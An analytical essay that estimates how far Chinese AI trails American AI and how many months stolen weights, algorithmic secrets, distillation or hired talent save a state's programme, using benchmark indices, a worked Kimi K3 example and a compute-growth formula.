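# Estimating how much stolen or copied technology speeds up a state's AI programme

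## What it means for a transfer to save time

States have long tried to obtain foreign technology by spying, hiring specialists, taking products apart and reading what others publish. A handful of American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that Chinese companies trail them by seven months on average. When a state obtains some of the leader's technology, its own programme usually reaches a given capability sooner than it would have alone. Analysts try to estimate how much sooner, in months or years, for AI programmes, as intelligence services once did for foreign nuclear programmes.

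### Two dates, one of them never observed

Time saved is the date on which a state would have reached a capability without the transfer, minus the date on which it reaches that capability with the transfer. For example, a state that builds a model of some standard in November 2026, and would otherwise have built it in May 2027, has saved six months. Anyone can check the November date afterwards, but the May date is counterfactual and has to be estimated. Most of the error in any figure for time saved comes from that estimate.

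An estimate of the time a transfer saved has to specify what the counterfactual removes. "Without the transfer" may mean without one particular theft, in which case the state still has its journals, its other sources and its own engineers, who would have worked on the problem. It may also mean without any help from abroad. Three estimates for China differ partly because the writers disagree and partly because they remove different kinds of help. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts China three to six months behind, and quotes Saif Khan, a Washington analyst, who thinks the gap could almost double if Chinese firms stopped training on the outputs of American models. The newsletter ChinaTalk writes the counterfactual gap as "seven months plus X" and arrives at 13 to 14 months, but its X also includes stolen secrets, second-hand training data and techniques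 that American firms have already proven. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* contrasts a gap of one to two years with one of four to five, and the help it counts includes smuggled chips.

### Time saved, the gap and the bill

Neither the gap between two countries nor the money the recipient avoided spending measures the time a transfer saves, though people often use one or the other. For example, suppose country A leads country B. Early in 2026, B steals a training method from A, and in the same months A cuts off B's supply of advanced chips.

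| | First capability level | Second level, with the stolen method | Second level, without it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reaches it | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| B reaches it | November 2025 | November 2026 | May 2027 |
| B's lag | 10 months | 10 months | 16 months |

The theft saved B six months, because the chip shortage would otherwise have stretched its lag behind A from ten months to sixteen. An observer who compares the lag before and after the theft may miss this saving, since the lag was ten months both times. They could also infer a saving where there was none. If A had paused its own work for half a year, the gap would have narrowed even if B had stolen nothing and saved no time.

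Now suppose that the stolen method cuts the computation B needs for the new model by three quarters. The number of months this saves depends on whether B was waiting for chips. In the example it was, so needing less computation let B train the model earlier. A country with idle chips would save the same share of computation but might finish only a few weeks sooner, since it would still have to prepare the data, test the design and wait for the run to end.

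The gap between countries can also be measured in two ways, which the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two are equal if the follower advances along the leader's path at the speed the leader did, but otherwise they can differ a lot. On trend lines that scaling01 fitted in July 2026, the backward-looking gap was about six months, but the Chinese line would reach the strongest American model's score eleven months after that model's release.

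Most published estimates of the gap are backward-looking, because these need only past data. Time saved depends on the follower's future progress. If the milestone is the leader's present capability, time saved equals the forward-looking gap without the transfer minus the forward-looking gap with it. Many commentators instead add or subtract months from a backward-looking gap, which works only while both countries keep a steady pace.

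### How developers make and run a model

How much time a transfer saves depends on which step of the work it replaces. A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine them with the user's input. Training sets the weights. In its early stage, pre-training, the developer's computers adjust them until the model predicts well how texts from the internet continue. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developers set a goal, such as solving a mathematical problem, let the model make many attempts, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. According to the Hindustan Times, American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques of this sort, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

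Running a finished model, which is called inference, costs very little per answer. The American research organisation RAND (2024) put the price at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The same study cites a reported 78 million dollars for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that a training run uses. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same arithmetic, so analysts use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result helps a developer as much as doubling its chips would. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report yearly gains of roughly threefold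 from algorithms and fivefold from compute, or about fifteenfold combined. Analysts can use this growth rate to convert a technical advantage into months.

### Four things that a state can obtain

Stealing a model's weights is the most complete form of transfer. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes the weights as a file, probably several terabytes in size, that gives a thief the capability without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The thief can also modify the model and build on it. RAND lists only compute for inference and the model's architecture as further requirements, and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

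Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for designing and training models. Toner observes that such a secret often fits into a few sentences, and that in 2023 an intruder took some from OpenAI's internal communications. The recipient of a secret still has to train a model, but can apply the improvement to one model after another, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model helpful. A state that had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model it went on to train.

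A state can also save time without a break-in by paying to use the leader's stronger model and training its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. Toner stresses that distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. It does let the recipient shorten or skip some phases of development, above all the costly work of producing good training data.

The last channel is people. Researchers who change employer take with them the methods they know and the judgement to apply them. For China this channel looks narrower than the headlines about famous returnees suggest. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025.

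### Why the same theft helps two states by different amounts

Economists call a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it "absorptive capacity". For an AI programme, this capacity consists of staff, chips, data and engineering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is useful only to an actor that can carry it out, though an actor too weak to use a secret may sell it to a stronger one. They expect the value of model weights to vary less from one thief to another. Chips still matter for weights, because they limit how many copies of the model a state can run at once.

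A stolen recipe saves a state the most time when the recipe is the only thing it lacks. It saves little time for a state without large computing clusters or without engineers who have trained a large model before, and none for a state that has already found an equivalent method. The strongest recipient therefore does not always gain the most.

The time a transfer saves also depends on the recipient's chips, because some methods are more useful to a recipient with more of them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites evidence that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, raising effective compute by a larger factor in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, as an example. Applying a single efficiency factor to every recipient will therefore overstate the gain for those with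 few chips.

Part of what makes a recipe work is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people carry and documents do not record, such as a feel for which warning signs in a training run are harmless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the same recipe may exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so a thief who copies the files gets only part of it. It is hard to say how large the tacit part is in AI. The same researchers think that some of the most valuable ideas, including the transformer's attention mechanism, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call, which suggests that a competent recipient can sometimes do without the original developers. However, Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers well placed to copy, still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They knew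 roughly what the leader did but still had to find out what works on their own machines.

### How long the benefit lasts

A transfer can give a state a temporary benefit, in which it reaches one milestone early and then falls back to its old schedule, or a lasting one, in which it also reaches later milestones sooner. Stolen weights tend to give a temporary benefit because they provide one finished model, and the advantage fades as the state's own models, or ones it can download freely, catch up. Stolen methods tend to help for longer because the state can reuse them. Stolen weights may also have a lasting benefit, since the stolen model can help write code or produce training data for its successor.

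Even a lasting benefit shrinks if the secret would have come out anyway. Suppose a state steals a method that its owner would have published eight months later. Without the theft, the state could have taken the same steps once the method was published. So the theft cannot save much more than eight months on any milestone, provided the state's staff and chip supply do not shrink in the meantime. It will usually save less, because the state's engineers would have made other progress while they waited.

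Simple arithmetic can overstate the time a transfer saves, especially for a state with few chips. Suppose a state obtains a method that halves a training run of 600,000 chip-months. With 100,000 chips, it finishes in three months instead of six. With 10,000 chips, it finishes in 30 months instead of 60, and seems to have saved ten times as much time. But the state would be unlikely to take 60 months without the transfer, because somebody would publish an equally good method long before then and the state would adopt it.

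Rediscovery in AI can be quick. Epoch AI recounts that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers), several other laboratories had their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. It also describes how a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Epoch AI suspects that an announcement alone speeds up competitors, because they then know the result is possible. But both delays start when the leader shows its result. A state that steals a method well before then also gains the time between the theft and the announcement, and firms may keep some methods secret for much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the useful life of an insight at anywhere from weeks to years.

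Copying can also take a follower only as far as the leader, because nobody can copy what the leader has not yet made. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese press report that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade his AI division to distil other companies' models, partly because distillation would at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let the company surpass its rivals. This is a paraphrase of a remark at an internal meeting, so the wording may not be exact. Epoch AI makes the same point on general grounds, but adds that a follower who has caught up finds it easier to overtake later with its own innovations. If copying displaces the research that would have produced those innovations, a transfer can save months on the next model but add months to a later one.

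### What depends on the number

Companies and governments need to estimate how much time a theft would save a rival before they can decide how much to spend on security. The strictest protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe involves isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, all of which slow research down. Whether it is worth the delay depends on how many months a rival would gain from a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave that question open and ask each organisation to judge the value of its own secrets.

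Export controls raise the related question of how much time a state loses when it is denied technology. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI firms, so its estimate is not neutral. Controls also change how much a transfer helps. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the president of Tencent, a Chinese technology group, already expects slower training and delayed updates. A firm in that position would gain more from a method that saves computing power, as long as it still has enough chips to use it.

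The size of the lead also bears on whether a leading country can slow down for safety without losing its lead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argued that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. That reasoning treats the follower's speed as independent of the leader's, but if part of the follower's speed comes from copying, a slower leader also leaves it less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that if American laboratories held their models back for six more months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from.

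## Measuring how far one country's AI trails another's

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to ten months. Analysts make most of these estimates the same way. They score both countries' models on a common scale, take the follower's best score on a given day, and find when the leader first had a model that good. The time between the two dates is the backward-looking gap. The result depends heavily on which tests go into the scale and how precise the scores are.

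### One scale for many models

Developers rarely run the same tests on every model, and a test that was hard in 2023 may be too easy to separate the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one number. It relies on item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. As scaling01 explains, Epoch AI estimates one number for each model, its capability, and two for each benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50 per cent, and its slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point:

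expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's software then finds the values that best fit all the observed scores at once, so a model can get an ECI without taking every test. Anthropic has adopted the same method, and its version puts the difficulty of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, slightly below 130. Claude 3 Opus has a capability just under that, so the formula predicts that it will answer slightly fewer than half the questions correctly. It answered 50.4 per cent correctly.

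The units are arbitrary, because Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress at the frontier.

Epoch AI measures how far China trails the United States by taking, for each day, the best Chinese score so far and finding the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher. It treats models within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. In December 2025 no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so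 the gap was about eight months.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, it has an ECI of 157.33, the highest of any Chinese model. The first American model to score at least as much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55, which came out on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) before Kimi K3.

The table repeats this calculation for a score three points lower and a score three points higher.

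| Kimi K3's score | First American model at least as good | Its release | Gap on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154.33 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) | 11 December 2025 | 7.1 months |
| 157.33 (Epoch AI's estimate) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 160.33 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71) | 23 April 2026 | 2.8 months |

An error of three points is quite possible. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a 90 per cent interval from 154.74 to 159.70, and the two ends lead to the same two American models as the outer rows of the table. Scores also change as more test results come in. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 Pro at 152.0 in its data of December 2025 and at 155.1 nine months later. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3 shortly after its launch, when few results were available.

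The estimated gap also depends on the rule for matching models. Kimi K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, the last record-setting American model it beat, and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex instead gives 5.3 months, and using the straight line that Epoch AI fitted through the American records gives 5.1 months. Epoch AI's rule that models within a point of each other are equal still gives 4.4 months, but if Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point more, it would have tied with GPT-5.4 Pro and the gap would have dropped to 2.8 months.

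The day of the measurement makes a similar difference. On 15 July, the day before Kimi K3's launch, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the same calculation gives a gap of 7.1 months. The gap falls to 4.4 months a day later, then grows by a day each day until a Chinese company beats Kimi K3. None had by 1 September, when the gap was 5.9 months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. An average over a year or more is therefore a better guide than a figure from the week of a big release, when most of the headlines appear.

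### Other measurements

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses item response theory, but estimates a difficulty for each individual task and leaves out the slope. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April, CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four.

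CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which put it eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put it level with American models that were two months old. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, which DeepSeek did not have to do. Epoch AI's ECI also supports CAISI's estimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the index, just below GPT-5, which puts it 8.5 months behind by the simple method above.

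The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks only. NDTV reports that its researchers found two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the researchers had put the gap at six to ten months. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while developers of closed models keep theirs private.

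Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag using data from METR, a research organisation that rates a model by how long a task it can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's fitted curves put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. However, Epoch AI, using the ECI, found a similar average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

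Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and private ones, whose questions are secret. In his analysis, Chinese models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

| Measurement | Models compared | Tests | Gap in months |
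|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | Many benchmarks, combined in the ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Best Chinese and best American that it tested | Five domains, two non-public benchmarks | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Chinese open-weight and leading closed | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed | METR's task lengths | 4.4 |
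| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | ECI | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Tveit Ihle, first half of 2026 | Chinese and American | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle, first half of 2026 | Chinese and American | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

### Training towards public tests

The most likely reason Tveit Ihle's two figures differ is that Chinese developers, possibly unintentionally, train their models to do well on public tests. This makes any gap estimated from public benchmarks too small. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may have this problem, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

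CAISI's results show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on three public sets of competition mathematics, with 97 per cent against 92 on one of them, but far lower on the two non-public benchmarks. It solved 46 per cent of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, against 63 per cent for Opus 4.6, and scored 44 against 60 on PortBench, a test of rewriting software in another programming language.

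This doesn't prove that training towards the tests explains the whole difference, because the non-public benchmarks also measure other skills. DeepSeek's model also trailed by 14 points on a cyber benchmark that CAISI built from a university's existing training challenges and does not list among the two it kept back from developers. In June 2026 the research firm Artificial Analysis published a new test of office work. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 could not have trained for it, but still beat OpenAI's two-month-old GPT-5.5.

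### Uneven skills

A model can be level with the frontier in one skill and a year behind in another. The Hindustan Times reported that GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks and a year behind on another of common-sense trick questions. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing fast code for graphics chips, but in advanced mathematics it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

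The overall gap therefore depends on how much weight each skill gets. Agent tasks, which a model carries out in many steps, and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On that index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind, compared with roughly five months on the ECI. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* also cites Artificial Analysis but puts the gap at a couple of weeks. It quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report is titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

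Fedasiuk's title may be right about everyday programming, but it doesn't hold for mathematics. Someone worried about cyber attacks would do better to use the British figure for cyber tasks than any average. A specific figure is also better for estimating the time a transfer saves, because that time always refers to a particular capability.

The forecasts differ as well. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. Mozilla estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open-weight models would also catch up within a year or so. I would not put much weight on any of these dates.

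### Which models stand for a country

Mozilla's figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. People often confuse the two comparisons because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Meta and other American companies have also published open-weight models, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights.

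Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models lagged by seven months over nearly the same period. One reason is that Meta's Llama models were better than any Chinese model for part of that time. Another is that Epoch AI used a more generous rule for the open-weight comparison, counting an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead was statistically significant. For the first five months of 2026, this rule gives the four-month lag in the table, while requiring a strictly higher score gives six months.

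The measured gap also depends on which Chinese model is used. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier and has a higher ECI, 151.0 against 149.2. On the day DeepSeek released V4 Pro, China was 8.5 months behind measured by that model and 5.2 months behind measured by Kimi K2.6. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so it isn't certain that Kimi K2.6 was the better model.

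### Release dates

All these measurements date a model by its release, although its developer has it before then. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, although it's unclear whether this was exactly the same version. By scaling01's estimate, the model's ECI was about 161, well above Kimi K3's. Dating it from February would make the gap to Kimi K3 at least 4.7 months instead of 4.4.

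Measurements from release dates are more likely to understate the American lead than to overstate it. Companies in both countries have their models before they release them, and these delays would cancel out if they were equally long, but American companies probably wait longer. They test for safety more thoroughly, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the true gap, and they sometimes hold back their strongest models altogether.

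Together, these biases suggest that the estimates of around four months are too low for China as a whole. A gap of about six to nine months seems more plausible for general capability in mid-2026, with a shorter gap in the skills that Chinese companies concentrate on. This range is a judgement, because nobody has regularly run a large set of private tests on the best models of both countries.

### Why the gap doesn't show what a transfer saved

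Even if all these problems were solved and the gap for Kimi K3's level of capability were exactly 4.4 months, that figure would not show how much time Moonshot saved by using American technology. The gap runs from 5 March, when the United States reached that level, to 16 July, when China did. The time saved depends on a third date, when Moonshot would have reached the same level without American technology. With the same 4.4-month gap, Moonshot saved two months if that date is mid-September and six if it is mid-January 2027.

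Three American security agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a claim that Mozilla's report calls "asserted, and unshown". Whether or not it's true, the 4.4-month gap already reflects the help that Chinese companies get from published research and from knowing what has worked elsewhere. If it is true, the gap also reflects whatever help Moonshot got from the extracted data.

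Tracking the gap over time doesn't isolate the effect of copying either. To date the start of large-scale distillation, scaling01 looked for an unnatural speed-up in Chinese progress, and found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation is one possible cause, but catching up may also be easier than leading, the companies may have trained towards that index, or the two fastest-growing Chinese companies may have been lucky.

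Estimates of time saved need evidence beyond benchmark scores. For example, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a figure of 13 to 14 months, but only the first six or seven are a measured gap. The rest is an estimate of how much China gains by following closely behind the United States.

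## Turning stolen algorithms and know-how into months

Analysts who know what a state has stolen can estimate the time saved without measuring a gap between countries. They estimate how much the stolen technology improves the state's efficiency, then calculate how long the state would have taken to make the same improvement on its own. The formula for the second step is short, but its inputs are very uncertain.

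### The conversion formula

Suppose that a state's effective compute grows by a factor of A every year, and that it needs G times its present effective compute to build a certain model. Without a theft, it gets there after ln(G) / ln(A) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the state steals a method that multiplies its effective compute by m, it only has to grow by a factor of G/m, which takes ln(G/m) / ln(A) years. The difference between the two, times 12, is the number of months saved:

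months saved = 12 × ln(m) / ln(A)

G cancels out, so the state saves the same number of months on every later model, as long as its growth rate stays the same.

A method that cuts the computation needed for a given result by three quarters has an m of 4. If the state's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the method saves 12 × 1.386 / 2.708 = 6.1 months. A method with an m of 10 saves 10.2 months, and one with an m of 100 saves 20.4. Each doubling of m adds about three months, so an analyst who estimates m at 10 when it is really 5 overstates the saving by only about three months.

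The formula assumes that the state can use the method at once. In practice it has to start a new training run, which Epoch AI suggests could plausibly take three months. A state that would have built the model in five months anyway can save at most two months, even if the formula gives 6.1.

### How fast effective compute grows

The growth rate A is the yearly growth of training compute multiplied by the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers disagree much more about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows.

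The standard estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this and later estimates, and gives the threefold figure a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 64. One reason for the uncertainty is that the 2024 paper assumes all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

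Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold a year. They combined benchmark results into a single capability score, the method behind the ECI, and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share one training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But each generation has only four models, and the result depends heavily on which generation is used to estimate k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of four a year, and Llama 3.1 alone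 gives twenty. Ho and colleagues put the full range at one to fifty.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The post measures how fast the least compute any developer needs to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's index falls after a model first reaches that score. The median decline was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the method is noisy. One commenter objected that newer models are more likely to have trained towards the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. The post's final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is about twentyfold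 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's review gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The table shows the months saved under each estimate, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | A | Months saved, m = 4 | Months saved, m = 10 | Months saved, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
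| 6-fold | 30 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 16-fold | 80 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 60-fold | 300 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 9.7 |

The faster the field moves, the fewer months a given m saves. But analysts rarely know m directly. They may know only that a thief took roughly a year's worth of the leader's algorithmic progress, in which case m is the yearly rate of that progress. The theft then saves more months when progress is faster, from 4.9 at threefold a year to 6.3 at sixfold, 7.6 at sixteenfold and 8.6 at sixtyfold. An analyst who takes m from one study and A from another, with different definitions of progress, can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size.

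The fivefold growth in training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's review notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If compute did not grow at all and algorithms improved tenfold a year, an m of 4 would save 7.2 months.

### Whose growth rate belongs in the formula

The formula uses the recipient's growth rate without the theft, because the months saved are those it would have needed to make the same improvement at its normal pace. Analysts tend to use the leader's rate, since the data on American companies are better. For a state with few chips, this can understate the saving. If export controls limited its training compute to doubling each year and its algorithms improved threefold each year, A would be 6, and an m of 4 would save 9.3 months instead of 6.1.

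A follower may also improve its algorithms faster than the leader does, because it can see what has worked elsewhere. MIRI's sixteenfold to sixtyfold figures measure this catch-up. With sixteenfold algorithmic progress and twofold growth in compute, A would be 32 and the same secret would save 4.8 months. The two corrections have opposite effects, so the leader's rate may be about right by coincidence.

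The catch-up rate is the better choice for estimating the effect of a single theft. Estimating the effect of all foreign help requires the rate at which the state would improve on its own. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that rate for a country whose engineers have always read the same literature as everyone else.

### Why the same secret has a different m for different thieves

The transformer helps more in large training runs, so its m depends on the recipient's chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older language architecture. According to Epoch AI's review, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. With A at 15, these factors convert to 8.2 and 14.4 months.

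The experiments were tiny by the standards of 2026, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real training runs. It concludes that, at the compute levels of 2023, the step from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. A state that had stolen the transformer would have gained far more than one that had stolen any one of the smaller refinements since, so average rates of progress are a poor guide to the value of a particular secret.

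Better data may explain much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and tenfold progress a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI's review finds that hard to attribute to algorithms, since the two designs are fairly similar, and suggests that carefully filtered and machine-generated training data accounts for most of the gain. If so, a thief who copies a description of the training method but not the data gets a smaller m than the published rates suggest. A theft from a data supplier might be worth more. Toner told the Senate that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

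### The claim that secrets are worth 10 to 100 times the compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a very large m in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from a trend of roughly threefold algorithmic progress a year and adds gains from better ways of using a finished model. These gains add up to several factors of ten over the years before companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. Because the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods, he expects American companies to be years ahead if they protect their secrets. That lead could equal 10 to 100 times the compute, whereas he thinks export controls raise China's computing costs perhaps threefold.

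With A at 15, Aschenbrenner's range converts to 10 to 20 months. But his m covers all the secrets a leader might build up, and a thief can take only those that exist at the time of the theft. At half an order of magnitude a year, a leader needs two years to accumulate a factor of 10 and four years for a factor of 100. His figures therefore hold only if the rival would otherwise have gone two to four years without finding, buying or reading about the same methods.

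The gaps that analysts measured in 2026 are a rough check on this. If A is 15, a Chinese lag of six to nine months means a shortfall of about four to eight times in effective compute, including the effect of China's lack of chips. A secret worth a factor of 10 would then put a Chinese company ahead of the American frontier as soon as it finished training a model with it, which seems unlikely for any single theft today. If A is 80, the same lag means a shortfall of 9 to 27 times, and a tenfold gain from one secret would be plausible.

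Aschenbrenner could also answer that the gap is small because the secrets have already leaked. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development, agrees that they leak. Its *Why America Wins* argues that companies in both countries constantly learn one another's methods from papers, from conversations with each other's models and from the researchers they hire away, which keeps any algorithmic gap small. If so, a theft gives the recipient something it would have learned fairly soon anyway, and the theft's m may be large for only a few months.

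Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger for a breakthrough that has no substitute. He expected companies to run out of useful text to train on, and thought that a state without the leader's way past this "data wall" would be stuck even with far more chips. The formula doesn't work in that case, because extra compute can't replace the secret. The time saved is the time until the state finds the method itself or somebody publishes it. For reasoning models, probably the most important advance since he wrote, that happened within months of OpenAI's announcement.

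### Whether copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. With equally good algorithms and an A of 15, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 10.2 months behind. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for having less compute: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leader, so a method that everyone adopts leaves the gap unchanged.

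Scarcity pushes engineers towards efficient designs, and DeepSeek invented several. But a company with more chips can test more ideas, and it gains more from methods that work best in large runs. It can also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore thinks that, if anything, the leaders have the advantage in invention.

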